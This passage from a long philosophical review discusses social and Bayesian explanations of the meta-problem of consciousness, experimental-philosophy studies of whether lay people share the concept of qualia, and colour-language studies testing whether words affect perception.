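Unlike Kurthen, Singer does not think that culture creates experience. In *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy* (2025), he points out that people readily credit babies with consciousness before they can speak, and that there are good reasons to think animals have sensations and emotions. He adds that granting animals awareness does not seem to raise a deep problem, because it is one cognitive ability among many that scientists can identify from outside. People are instead baffled by their own experience, as they know it from the inside.

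The evidence for the four premises is uneven. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied priors in perception extensively. But Singer admitted in 2019 that he was not competent to validate some of his other assumptions, including the claims that social realities act as priors and influence how people perceive themselves. He thought other researchers could test them. The argument needs these claims, because the way a brain interprets light does not show that learning about greed changes how someone perceives their own toothache.

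Something can also seem immaterial without seeming inexplicable. Greed and money are immaterial in Singer's sense, but nobody thinks there is a hard problem of greed, because people's behaviour explains it. If feelings seemed immaterial only in the way greed does, they should be no more mysterious than greed. Singer can reply that people think the inner agent, unlike greed, is free of the laws of nature. But they think so because they cannot see the neurons behind their own thoughts, and a solitary creature could not see its neurons either. The invisibility of the brain therefore explains more than the example of the cave dwellers does.

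People can also stop believing in the immaterial agent and still find experience puzzling. White notes that Levine, who named the explanatory gap, is a materialist. Singer reasonably replies that understanding how a visual illusion works does not make it go away, so a materialist could still perceive themselves as two-sided while believing they are not.

The remaining difficulty is animals and babies. If a bat has sensations, one can ask why its brain processes come with any feeling, and the answer cannot be that the bat has an exaggerated idea of itself. Singer treats the bat's awareness as an ability that observers can identify, but that is access consciousness, which Nagel was not asking about. Singer claims only to have "alleviated" the hard problem, and grants that intuition and scientific evidence will go on conflicting. He suggests that people may get used to this, as they got used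 to physicists treating matter and energy as one. But physicists have an equation that relates matter to energy, and nobody has a comparable one for neurons and feelings.

### The wish to be understood

Society may not be needed to explain the puzzlement. In *Bayesing Qualia*, Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019) start, as Singer does, from a brain that interprets its input, and they explain how it could become puzzled on its own. They describe the brain as making inferences at several levels, with the lower levels dealing with raw stimulation and the higher ones with the world. Between them are states such as redness and pain, which the brain has good reason to treat as especially certain, since an animal that hesitated over the red of a predator's beak might be eaten.

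A more sophisticated creature can consider different explanations for the same intermediate state. The clear liquid in the fountain might be water or vodka, or the whole scene might be a dream. The creature realises that it can be sure of how things look but wrong about how they are. It comes to see these states as special and increasingly mysterious, belonging neither to the world nor to its theories about the world. The creature can thus arrive at something close to C. I. Lewis's notion of the given without interacting with other creatures.

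Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, think this leaves out why anyone would *talk* about qualia. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, hold that humans have an evolved wish to make their inner states known to others, for its own sake. Chimpanzees and other animals can tell when they are uncertain, and some will decline a difficult memory test, but they do not invent signs to convey what their states are like. Apes that have learned artificial symbols use them mainly to get things. (Fernando and colleagues also cite Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy of eleven with no language, who seemed to long for one.)

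Fernando and colleagues add that even the example of the red beak relies on a convention, since languages divide up the colours differently. Clark and colleagues could answer that a brain can be in a highly certain state without having the word "red" for it. This reply seems right, and it limits the criticism. Both accounts could be true, since Clark and colleagues explain how a creature could come to have a puzzling state, while Fernando and colleagues explain why it would want to describe that state to someone else and be frustrated by the attempt.

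The frustration arises because words carry far less information than the optic nerve. Fernando and colleagues take from the vision scientist David Marr an estimate that the optic nerve carries about ten million bits per second, from roughly a million fibres that each fire ten times a second. For words, they use a finding that adults read non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, this comes to about 190 bits per second. They put the difference at two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures the optic nerve carries about fifty thousand times as much, which is nearly five orders of magnitude.

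However many words people coin, those words will not capture most of what reaches the eye. Fernando and colleagues think people notice the remainder, fail to put it into words, and call it ineffable. They do not say the remainder is an illusion. They disagree with Dennett, arguing that seeing something pink involves more than judging it to be pink, because the experience also has a felt warmth and the pink stands out against a green background.

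The figure of ten million bits measures traffic in the optic nerve, not experience, since the brain processes much of this input without the person being aware of it. To connect this traffic to experience, Fernando and colleagues cite an experiment by Landman and colleagues, in which observers retained more information about a scene than they could report. Block takes such results as evidence that phenomenal consciousness is richer than access consciousness. Someone who rejects his distinction can say that the extra information was available to the observers but not yet conscious. Experience may still be much richer than speech, but the ratio of fifty thousand to one does not show how much richer.

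Fernando and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that external representations such as words, gestures and drawings are a precondition for access consciousness. They point out that children who talk to themselves while solving a problem do worse when experimenters stop them from talking, and that adults can keep track of more items when they write things down. These findings show that speech and writing extend what a person can hold in mind, but not that a person without them would lack access consciousness. Block's point to Dennett about simpler animals also counts against the claim. The explanation of the puzzle doesn't depend on it, because people who already had access consciousness could be just as frustrated by the narrowness of words.

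Language's limited capacity to convey detail cannot fully explain the puzzle, because it affects descriptions of everything. A description of a forest leaves out almost every leaf, but we don't conclude from this that botany faces an explanatory gap. The puzzle is also just as hard for simple experiences, such as a steady tone or a uniform patch of red, as for complicated ones. Fernando and colleagues would say that even plain red involves a rich pattern in how stimulation changes as the eyes and head move. But if Mary studied that pattern for years before leaving her room, seeing red would still seem to teach her something.

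Fernando and colleagues say that an explanation normally succeeds if it lets an audience grasp a pattern. An explanation of how yeast raises bread, for example, does not have to produce bread. But people want others to share what they feel, so they reject any explanation of experience that fails to convey the feeling. Fernando and colleagues believe that if people could judge explanations of experience by the ordinary standard, the explanatory gap would collapse.

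This is a good diagnosis of the complaint that a book about the bat's brain doesn't let readers know what echolocation is like, but it fits Chalmers's question less well. A patient who asks why an inflamed nerve hurts already feels the ache and may have no wish for the dentist to share it. Fernando and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their account "does not touch the logic of the hard problem itself", and they leave open why physical systems have experience at all.

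Fernando and colleagues also offer a social explanation of why zombies are easy to imagine. In Haiti, a zombie was a corpse that a sorcerer had revived to labour without a will of its own, an image that enslaved people had shaped on the plantations. American films later turned it into an empty-headed consumer, and Fernando and colleagues think this change reflects a wider Western shift from concern with relations between people to concern with private inner life. They suggest that the idea also has roots in infancy. When psychologists ask a parent to stop responding and keep a blank face, the baby meets a body without the expected feeling, becomes distressed, tries to win the parent back and eventually withdraws.

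The history explains where the word came from, and perhaps some of its appeal. The experiment with babies is less relevant, because the baby learns to fear a blank-faced parent who has stopped behaving like someone with feelings. Chalmers's argument is about a zombie that behaves exactly like someone with feelings, so it would still smile, coo and pick the baby up.

Fernando and colleagues suggest building the wish to be understood into artificial agents. In their simulations, agents rewarded for influencing one another and for being influenced preferred one another's company to that of inanimate objects. They also point to methods that train neural networks to express their internal states in concepts humans can read, and they take the success of these methods to confirm that a drive to be understood can be a training objective. None of this bears directly on the meta-problem, as it would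 if an agent that had not learned the idea from human texts started reporting that its own states were impossible to explain.

### Rival explanations of the same remark

White has a more general objection to the hope that the meta-problem will help with the hard problem. Suppose a patient says that no brain scan could explain the ache. A dualist can hold that the patient has a non-physical experience that causes, or at least accompanies, the remark. A materialist can hold that the experience is physical and that introspection misrepresents it. An eliminativist, who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, can hold that the patient has only the misrepresentation. White argues that all three can explain the remark and that nobody can choose among their explanations without first taking a side on the hard problem.

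The social accounts face the same problem. A dualist could accept everything Fernando and colleagues say about the wish to be understood, and add that this wish is how people came to notice a gap that already existed. Astronomers also had social reasons for studying the planets, which exist regardless of those reasons. Concluding that there is no gap would require a further argument that people would believe in it whether or not it existed.

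But the social accounts remain rivals despite White's objection, because they differ over who should be puzzled. If Mandik is right, the puzzle should be rare among people who have never studied philosophy. If Singer is right, it should be common wherever people believe in an immaterial self, and weaker where they don't. Manzotti and Perconti would expect it to vary with a culture's ideas about the inner life. Fernando and colleagues describe talk of the hard problem as one local expression of a universal longing, so they should expect some form of the puzzle in every culture, though not always as a question about qualia. Clark and colleagues would expect it in any creature that can doubt its senses and reflect on that doubt, whatever its culture.

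## Whether people outside philosophy have the concept of qualia

Since about 2008, experimental philosophers have tried to find out whether people who have never studied philosophy share the puzzle about experience, or even have the concept of qualia. They use questionnaires and study how people use words.

Someone who has never met the word "qualia" may still have the concept, so researchers can't just ask people whether they have qualia. In the loose sense, a person has the concept if they think of seeing red, smelling coffee and having a toothache as alike in that each feels some way to whoever is in that state. The strict sense also requires believing that such feelings are private, ineffable and directly known. Having the concept in either sense doesn't commit a person to thinking there is a hard problem, since they can believe that toothaches feel some way and still expect neuroscientists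 to explain them completely.

### A company and a robot

In the first of these studies, published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences about an imaginary company sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 on average, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and think that companies are not phenomenally conscious.

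Sytsma and Machery offered a simpler explanation in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. People may doubt that a company can feel regret merely because it can't sigh or lie awake. When Sytsma and Machery gave students in Pittsburgh sentences about things Acme might do, "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. Recognizing that a company can't eat doesn't require the concept of qualia. Sytsma and Machery argued that a fair test has to compare two agents that behave in the same way.

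They ran such a test in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), which appeared in a journal in 2010. Participants read about either a student or a simple robot that did not look human. The agent had to find a red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door. In one version it did so. In the other, the box gave it an electric shock, and when told to move the box again it did not try. Participants then rated whether the agent saw red, or whether it felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Sytsma and Machery analysed answers from 372 philosophers, a group that included undergraduates majoring in the subject, and 231 other people. The average ratings were:

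| | Student saw red | Student felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Others | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so anyone who shares their concept should deny both to a robot that has no experience. Sytsma and Machery found that lay participants denied that a robot felt pain but said that it saw red, and concluded that these participants did not have the philosophers' concept.

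The averages show a less clear contrast than that conclusion suggests. Philosophers' rating for the robot seeing red was close to 4 ("not sure"), about a point and a half higher than their rating for it feeling pain. So philosophers were also more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain, though the difference was larger among non-philosophers.

Sytsma and Machery first thought that lay people distinguish states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In a further experiment, 177 participants were more willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31) than banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15). Isoamyl acetate is a chemical that smells of bananas, but few people know this, so its name suggests nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later abandoned this explanation and proposed that people take redness to be on the box and pain to be in the injured part of the body.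 On this view, a robot with a camera could detect the redness, but people presumably doubt that there is any pain in metal for it to feel.

Other researchers replicated the main result in a project that retested 40 experimental philosophy studies, again finding that lay people were more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red (Wyrwa 2022, *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*). Since then, the debate has mostly been about what lay people meant by this.

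Several critics, including Chalmers, objected that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a certain experience, or only telling red things from others, as a sorting machine does. If philosophers meant the first and lay people the second, they would answer differently even if they shared every concept. Sytsma tested this by also offering participants descriptions such as that the robot "detected" red, so they could credit it with sorting boxes without saying that it "saw" red. They still said that it saw red. But this does not rule out the critics' reading, since someone who takes seeing a colour to be just a way of detecting it would accept both descriptions.

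*No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir, 2019) extended the robot study across cultures and replaced "see" and "feel" with "experience", the plain English word that philosophers think is closest to "phenomenal consciousness". Lay participants still tended to say that the robot experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain. Chalmers wrote in 2020 that, on this evidence, "experience red" and "see red" are "less different than I thought". He concluded only that no single word reliably brings the concept to mind, not that people lack it.

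### Pain that nobody feels

The robot study is about which states people group together. Other studies are about pain alone, and they are relevant to one part of the strict sense of "qualia", the idea that people know their own sensations directly. Most philosophers of pain hold that someone has a pain if and only if they feel it, and they usually say this is common sense.

Studies suggest that many people outside philosophy think someone can have a pain without feeling it, or feel a pain without having it. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* reviews a 2020 study by Reuter and Sytsma in which participants read about badly injured soldiers who behave normally during a battle, deny feeling any pain, and complain of severe pain when the fighting stops. Participants had to choose whether an injured soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, or has no pain. About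 70 per cent chose unfelt pain. In an earlier study, 65 per cent thought it possible that a woman who had taken an antidepressant, and who felt as though she had a pain in her ankle, was only hallucinating the pain.

Reuter and Sytsma infer that most people think of pain as something in the body, which a person can have without noticing. A comparison of English and Korean speakers found no major differences. Other researchers, however, have found that people's answers depend a good deal on context, and some suspect that the word "pain" has more than one meaning.

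These answers are evidence against the claim that everyone outside philosophy already believes in qualia in the strict sense. They are poor evidence that people lack the loose concept, and may even suggest that they have it. To say that the soldier has a pain but doesn't feel it, a person must distinguish the pain from the feeling. Such a person may use "pain" for roughly what a doctor calls an injury, and "feeling it" for what philosophers call pain. If so, the participants use the word "pain" differently from philosophers but share their idea of what it is for something to hurt.

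### What people use the word "experience" for

Questionnaires supply the words that people respond to. Linguists can instead study what people say unprompted, using a *corpus*, a large collection of texts and transcripts. In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer did this for the word "experience", which Block, Chalmers and others treat as the everyday name for phenomenal consciousness.

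They drew 100 random uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic part of a corpus of about a billion words of American English, the academic part of the same corpus, and ten leading philosophy journals. Each then independently sorted all the uses into categories based on dictionary definitions. They agreed on the main category 93 per cent of the time.

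In the non-academic texts, "experience" mostly meant knowledge or skill and how one gets it, as in "work a couple years to get experience", or an event that someone goes through, as in "Curtis wanted a small-school experience". Only 3 per cent of the uses of "experience" and 2 per cent of the uses of "experiences" referred to a mental state. Even these five cases had an academic flavour. One was a quotation from a psychoanalyst, and another came from a professor on a television programme. In the philosophy journals, the shares were 35 per cent for "experience" and 75 per cent for "experiences". In articles on the philosophy of mind, they were 66 and 86 per cent.

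So philosophers who say that "experience" is the ordinary word for what they mean are mistaken about ordinary English. Sytsma and Fischer suggest how the mistake could have come about. When people call skydiving an exhilarating experience, they mean the jump. It takes only a small shift of attention to hear this as a remark about the exhilaration, and a philosopher who already thinks of exhilaration as a phenomenal state will hear "experience" as a name for such states.

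Sytsma and Fischer use this to argue that there is reason to doubt that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is widespread. Realists say that phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature of anyone's mental life. Sytsma and Fischer reply that if it were, people would have formed a concept of it, and English would have an ordinary word for that concept. "Experience" was the best candidate, but it does not express the concept in ordinary use. Of the other words they considered, "sensation" comes closest, but it does not cover seeing. They do not think that the corpus evidence alone justifies doubting that phenomenal consciousness exists.

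The weak step is the assumption that an obvious feature would have an ordinary word. Reuter, who also thinks that everyday language has no term for consciousness and calls this "the problem of a missing folk term", suggests that the term might be missing because it would be too general. People mostly talk at a middle level of generality, about tables and dogs, and use broader words such as "furniture" less often. "Consciousness" is broader still, since it covers emotions, bodily sensations and perceptions. In the same American corpus, "dog" occurs nearly 99,000 times and "living being" only 354 times, but this doesn't show that Americans lack the concept of a living thing. They seldom need to talk about all living things together, just as they seldom need a word for what feeling a toothache and seeing a sunset have in common.

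Children's speech fits this pattern. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children and adolescents, Reuter found 4,348 uses of "hurt" by children, 718 of "angry" and 43 of "itch", but only one of a word like "conscious". It came from a nine-year-old reading aloud a story about a sick rabbit, and it meant being awake. Children talk about how they feel from early on without using a general term like "conscious".

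### Other languages

Philosophers who write in English tend to assume that other languages have some equivalent of "consciousness". Reuter cites the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who writes in the *Dictionary of Untranslatables* that many do not. The British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes had already made a similar case in 1988, comparing the English word with the vocabularies of ancient Greek, Chinese and Croatian. If Wilkes and Balibar are right, the hard problem as usually worded cannot be posed to much of humanity without first explaining the English word "consciousness".

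The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that the same is true of "experience", which she regards as a construct of English rather than a basic human concept. She has spent much of her career looking for meanings that every language can express in a simple word, such as "think", "know", "want" and "feel". In a 2019 article she called phenomenal consciousness "a philosopher's construct" and recommended discussing the mind in terms such as "I think", "I feel" and "I know". According to her, no known language has a word that covers both what people see and what they feel.

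A person can pose the hard problem about pain in Wierzbicka's vocabulary by asking, "When something bad happens in my tooth, why do I feel something bad?" The question seems to keep most of its force, so the puzzle about pain does not depend on an English noun. The problem is harder to pose about colour. "When I look at a tomato, why do I see red?" sounds like a request for facts about eyes and brains, one of Chalmers's easy problems, and "Why do I feel red?" barely makes sense. To pose the hard problem about red, a philosopher has to persuade the listener that seeing is a kind of feeling. Lay people in the robot study resisted the same step when they said that the robot saw red but felt no pain.

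Chalmers disputes the claim about vocabulary, at least for English. He pointed out in 2020 that one can experience both disappointment and a concert, and he takes "experience" to express a single notion in both cases. Sytsma and Fischer reply that a concert is a public event, and that experiencing one means taking part in it, which involves much more than seeing and hearing certain things. The corpus supports their account of common usage. But Chalmers's more general point, that a concept need not have its own word, still holds. He also doesn't think people need one concept for everything from pains to colours. They may have separate concepts of how pain feels and how red looks, and find each of them puzzling.

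### Who sees a hard problem

Asking people whether consciousness puzzles them is easier than asking whether they have the concept of qualia. In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science would some day fully explain a range of phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less confident people were that science would explain it. But Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out that for the vast majority of items the average answer was still on the optimistic side of the scale. People seem to find experience harder to explain than other things, which looks like an intuition of an explanatory gap but is a weaker belief than that experience cannot be explained.

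The most direct test is Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), which reports four surveys run through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Díaz chose pain because the earlier studies suggested that it was the state most likely to seem mysterious. In the first survey, 58 people read that pain always goes with activity in a certain part of the brain, and that whether it throbs or stabs depends on where in that part the activity is. They also read a parallel text about water and H2O, a comparison that philosophers since Saul Kripke have used to try to show what is special about pain.

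On average, participants agreed as strongly that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain as that H2O fully explains the properties of water. Of the participants, 81 per cent agreed with the claim about pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" brain activity. In the second survey, some of the 64 participants read a shorter text or none, in case the scientific details had pushed people into agreeing. The figures hardly changed (81 and 77 per cent), though this time people agreed somewhat more with the claim about water than with the one about pain.

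For the third survey, Díaz rewrote the text to encourage doubt. It now called pain subjective and brain activity objective, and said that people had debated the relation between them for centuries and that it remained controversial. Agreement among 60 new participants fell to 47 per cent for explanation and 57 per cent for identity. Of the 26 who denied that pain is just brain activity, 15 gave reasons like "pain is more than just neural activity" and 15 cited reasons like the immaturity of brain science; four people gave both. The coders often disagreed when sorting these reasons, so the split is approximate. By this count, the first group, a quarter of the sample, had the intuition that philosophers describe.

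In the last survey, 119 people rated four statements, two denying a gap between pain and brain activity and two affirming one. On the combined score, 41 per cent leaned towards a gap and 48 per cent leaned against it. People who thought more highly of the science in the text were less inclined to see a gap. Neither attention to their feelings nor performance on puzzles that reward reflection made a significant difference. Díaz concludes that belief in a hard problem is not widespread, and that those who report it are mostly reacting to the state of the science.

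The first conclusion has better support than the second. Someone convinced that no brain scan could account for pain will naturally rate a study presented as doing so as poor science, so the low opinion of the science could be a result of the intuition instead of its cause. To check for this, Díaz tested whether attention to one's own experience explained the link, and found that it did not. But Díaz measured attention by agreement with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which has little to do with noticing what a pain is like.

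Even the first conclusion depends on what people meant by "explain". In the last survey, the average participant agreed slightly that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24, where 4 is neutral) and also that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). Participants who accepted one statement tended to reject the other, so most of them were not contradicting themselves, but they probably did not all mean the same thing by "explain". Many people would say that a doctor has fully explained a pain once they know its cause, whereas Levine's complaint was that a physical account of pain leaves unexplained why it feels the way it does.

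For comparison, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in late 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. One optional question was "Hard problem of consciousness (is there one?)" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). According to a summary of the results in SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 62 per cent answered yes and 30 per cent answered no.

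The gap between 62 per cent of philosophers and a quarter of Díaz's participants does not show that philosophical training produces the belief. The two groups were asked different questions in different circumstances. Philosophers answered a question about a famous phrase, and many of them probably meant only that consciousness is a difficult topic. People who already find experience mysterious may also be more likely to take up philosophy. Training is not enough to produce the belief, though, because nearly a third of the philosophers surveyed reject it.

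### What a questionnaire can show about a concept

Wyrwa thinks that none of this research has measured whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. To measure this, researchers would need to tell from people's answers whether they are thinking of how a state feels. They could draw attention to the feeling directly, but it is hard to do so without teaching the concept. In a 2014 study, Anthony Peressini told participants that people have an "inner life", whereas thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines do not. The participants' answers suggested that they recognised phenomenal consciousness, but critics objected that Peressini had given them the distinction beforehand.

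The alternative, according to Wyrwa, is to ask lay people about every kind of state that philosophers count as phenomenal, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, and about mental states that philosophers don't count as phenomenal, to see whether lay people divide them the same way. Wyrwa reviewed 16 papers and found that none covered all the kinds. Seeing red and feeling pain have much in common besides phenomenal character. For instance, both are automatic and carry information that matters for survival.

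Complete coverage is a reasonable demand on anyone who wants to show that people have the concept, because a few matching answers could be a coincidence. It is less reasonable as a reply to Sytsma and Machery, who wanted to show that people were not using it. Someone who calls whales fish is not using the zoologist's concept, whatever they say about other animals. Wyrwa's other objection to the study is more serious. Sytsma and Machery assumed that "see red" obviously refers to an experience, but whether lay people use the phrase that way is part of what they were trying to find out.

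All such studies are also limited because people can have a concept without using it on a particular occasion. People judging a robot that sorts boxes have no need to consider what the boxes look like to it. Chalmers can therefore accept most of the findings and still hold that the intuitions behind the hard problem are universal as a *disposition*, meaning that most people would have them if they reflected in the right way. Similarly, everyone has a blind spot in each eye, but few people notice it until somebody shows them how to look, and then nearly all of them can find it.

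The reply is fair, but if people have to be shown how to look, then phenomenal consciousness is not obvious to everyone in the way realists often say it is. Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, raises this as a "reverse meta-problem", asking why anyone should believe that phenomenal consciousness exists if few people share the intuition. The question is awkward for those who rest their case on common opinion. It is less awkward for Goff, who relies on what each person is immediately aware of and could say that a datum remains a datum even if most people have never described it.

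The claim about dispositions is also hard to test. There is an agreed procedure for finding the blind spot, and people who follow it report the same thing. But researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish prompting people to reflect on experience from talking them into a theory. Díaz's third survey prompted people a little, and perhaps a quarter of them responded as Chalmers would expect. Philosophers have had much more prompting, and most but not all of them respond that way. So the disposition may be common, but on this evidence it is not universal.

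Chalmers claimed only that most people have the tendency, or at least most reflective people in the West today. Much of the evidence comes from people who answered in English, which limits what it can show about whether the concept is a product of Western culture. If even most English speakers lack the concept, it may belong to a profession rather than a culture, as Mandik's view implies. This would count against Singer, who should expect the puzzle wherever people believe in an immaterial self. Díaz's participants would be a problem for Singer if they believe in such a self, but Díaz did not ask them whether they do.

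### Why the intuitions vary

Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, argues that if some people find experience inexplicable and others do not, that variation alone would be a problem for several explanations of the intuition. Chalmers's favoured explanation appeals to basic features of the mind, such as introspection's failure to reveal the mechanisms underneath. Clark and colleagues likewise trace the puzzle to how a brain handles its own certainties. Presumably all healthy people share such features, so these features cannot explain why only some people are puzzled.

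Irvine thinks that variation in people's judgements is a particular difficulty for realists, who would like to say that people judge experience to be inexplicable *because* of what it is like. But people who see no problem also have experiences, such as toothache. The more closely realists tie the judgement to the experience, the harder it is to explain why so many people have the experience without making the judgement. The variation is easier to explain by what Irvine calls shallower factors, such as styles of thinking, entrenched values or academic commitments. These may still be hard to change, so a person can be puzzled for life, whatever arguments they meet.

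The realist can answer that experience, or the way minds track it, might dispose everyone to see the problem, while education and temperament determine whether they do. This is coherent and resembles what Irvine calls a happy middle ground. It also concedes that culture influences who sees the problem, which is most of what Singer or Manzotti and Perconti want to claim about it.

People may also differ in how much weight they give a shared intuition. Irvine observes that everyone has intuitions they immediately overrule because they know better. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, for example, 16 per cent of respondents called zombies inconceivable, 24 per cent thought them possible, and the largest group, 37 per cent, said they were conceivable but not possible. Many in that group can presumably imagine a duplicate of themselves that feels nothing, as Chalmers invites them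 to, but do not think this tells them anything about what pain is.

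## Whether language changes experience itself

Psychologists have mostly used colour to study whether speakers of different languages have different experiences, a question that a questionnaire can't settle. Visible light varies continuously in wavelength, but every language divides it with a handful of words, and languages put the divisions in different places. Someone whose language has two words for a range of wavelengths might see those colours differently from someone whose language has one. Psychologists call this idea the Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf.

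Speakers of different languages may differ because words affect only what people judge or remember about a colour, or because words affect perception, so that the colour itself looks different. Constructivists about experience go further and hold that, without culture, there might be nothing it is like to see the colour at all. Evidence for one of these claims, whether from key presses, eye movements or brain waves, often has no bearing on the others.

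Memory studies illustrate the difficulty. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes a type of test in which people see a colour briefly and then pick it out of a pair. English speakers do better when the pair is a green and a blue than when it is two greens or two blues. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea that divides the colours differently, do better across the Berinmo boundaries instead. These results fit poorly with the finding about the Dani that Block cited against Dennett. But the psychologist Steven Pinker attributed results of this kind to memory. People who store a colour both as an image and as a word have two chances of remembering it, so the words may help them remember without changing how anything looks.

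### Two words for blue

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to call a thing either *goluboy* (light blue) or *siniy* (dark blue). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) used this distinction to design a test that Pinker's explanation would not cover. They recruited 26 native speakers of Russian and 24 of English around Boston and showed them three blue squares at a time, one above and two below. One of the lower squares matched the upper one exactly, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could to show which. All the squares stayed in view until they answered, so they had almost nothing to remember. Afterwards the Russian speakers sorted the 20 blues in the experiment into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and the English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue. The two groups put the boundary in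 nearly the same place.

When the two lower squares were close in colour, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average to respond if the squares lay on opposite sides of the boundary and 1,288 if they lay on the same side. English speakers took 900 and 914 milliseconds respectively, a negligible difference. When the squares were less similar, neither group was faster across the boundary.

Participants also did the task while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number and, separately, while remembering a pattern of black squares. Remembering the pattern left the Russian speakers' advantage intact, but rehearsing the digits removed it. Winawer and colleagues inferred that learning Russian had not permanently retuned the visual system, since the digits should then have made no difference. Words seem to play a part while a person is deciding. They might alter activity in visual areas of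 the brain, or they might contribute only later, when the person chooses a key. In the second case, the blues could look the same to everyone, and Russian speakers would just have an extra clue, that one square is *siniy* and the other is not. The results fit both explanations, so they are good evidence that language affects judgement but leave its effect on perception uncertain.

It may not be good evidence even about judgement. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suggested that the advantage could have arisen without any help from words:

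1. Against a light background, two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two pale ones, so people respond to them more slowly.
2. Many of the pairs from one side of the boundary were dark, while the pairs that crossed it were of medium lightness.
3. Differences in response time tend to be larger among people who respond slowly, and the Russian speakers were slower overall.
4. So the Russian speakers would show a larger gap between the two sorts of pair than the English speakers, even if the boundary had no effect.

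Martinovic and colleagues repeated the test with 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls in Aberdeen, giving each person 40 trials for every pair of colours, compared with four in the original study. They found no advantage at the boundary. They also found none among 20 Russian speakers in Moscow who had not learned a second language early in life.

In Aberdeen, Russian speakers switched from one Russian word for blue to the other more abruptly than the controls switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". But in Moscow, the boundary between the two Russian words moved when the experimenters showed more dark blues or more light ones, whereas the boundary between light blue and green stayed where it was. These results are about which word people choose for a colour, and choosing a word is a judgement.

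The 2020 study could not copy the first exactly, because its monitor could not reproduce five of the original 20 blues and the 2007 report had not specified the background. Darkness also does not fully explain the results. Dark blues are just as dark while someone rehearses digits, so an advantage that came from darkness should have survived in that condition, but the Russian speakers were slowest there. Perhaps chance played a part, given how few trials there were. At best, the effect of Russian's two blues appears only under particular conditions.

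Where language does help, it may do so by helping people use a difference that others can see equally well. Martinovic and colleagues cite a 2009 study of Korean, which has a basic word for a blue-green that has no simple name in English. Korean speakers were no better at detecting the smallest visible differences at the boundary of this color category, but they responded faster to larger ones. Category effects also don't appear at every color boundary. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, people are not especially sensitive to differences at the boundary between pink and purple.

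*Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) adds to the doubts. In the study, 20 people played a game in which cubes with a coloured stripe flew towards them, and they struck each cube with whichever of two sabers, one blue and one green, matched the stripe better. Each player made about 840 choices in a 16-minute block. When the range of stripes became bluer or greener, the border at which players changed sabers moved part of the way with it. A border also moved when the range contained no boundary between named colours. Aizenman and colleagues conclude that in fast matching people adapt to the colours they have just seen, and that colour words play only a limited role.

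### Seeing or missing a triangle

Language might also affect whether people notice something at all. Maier and Abdel Rahman, in *Native language promotes access to visual consciousness* (2018), tested this with the *attentional blink*, a brief lapse in which people who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images tend to miss the next. In each trial, participants watched 13 shapes flash past in just over a second, looking for a grey semicircle and then a coloured triangle. They then reported which way each had pointed.

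The triangle lay on a coloured circle. Triangle and circle were either two shades of blue, two shades of green, or one of each colour. Greek, like Russian, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and German does not. If the words matter, speakers of Greek and Russian should catch more triangles in the two blues than in the two greens, and speakers of German should not. When the triangle came soon after the semicircle, participants caught it in the following percentages of trials:

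| | Two greens | Two blues | Blue and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek speakers (28) | 59.4 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| German speakers (29) | 58.2 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Russian speakers (46) | 59.6 | 62.5 | 67.8 |

Maier and Abdel Rahman published their plan for the Russian experiment in advance, as a replication of the Greek one. They also recorded the brain waves of the Greek and German speakers. In the Greek speakers, a response that peaks about a tenth of a second after the triangle appears was larger for blue triangles than for green ones, and the larger response was associated with more detections. The German speakers showed no such difference.

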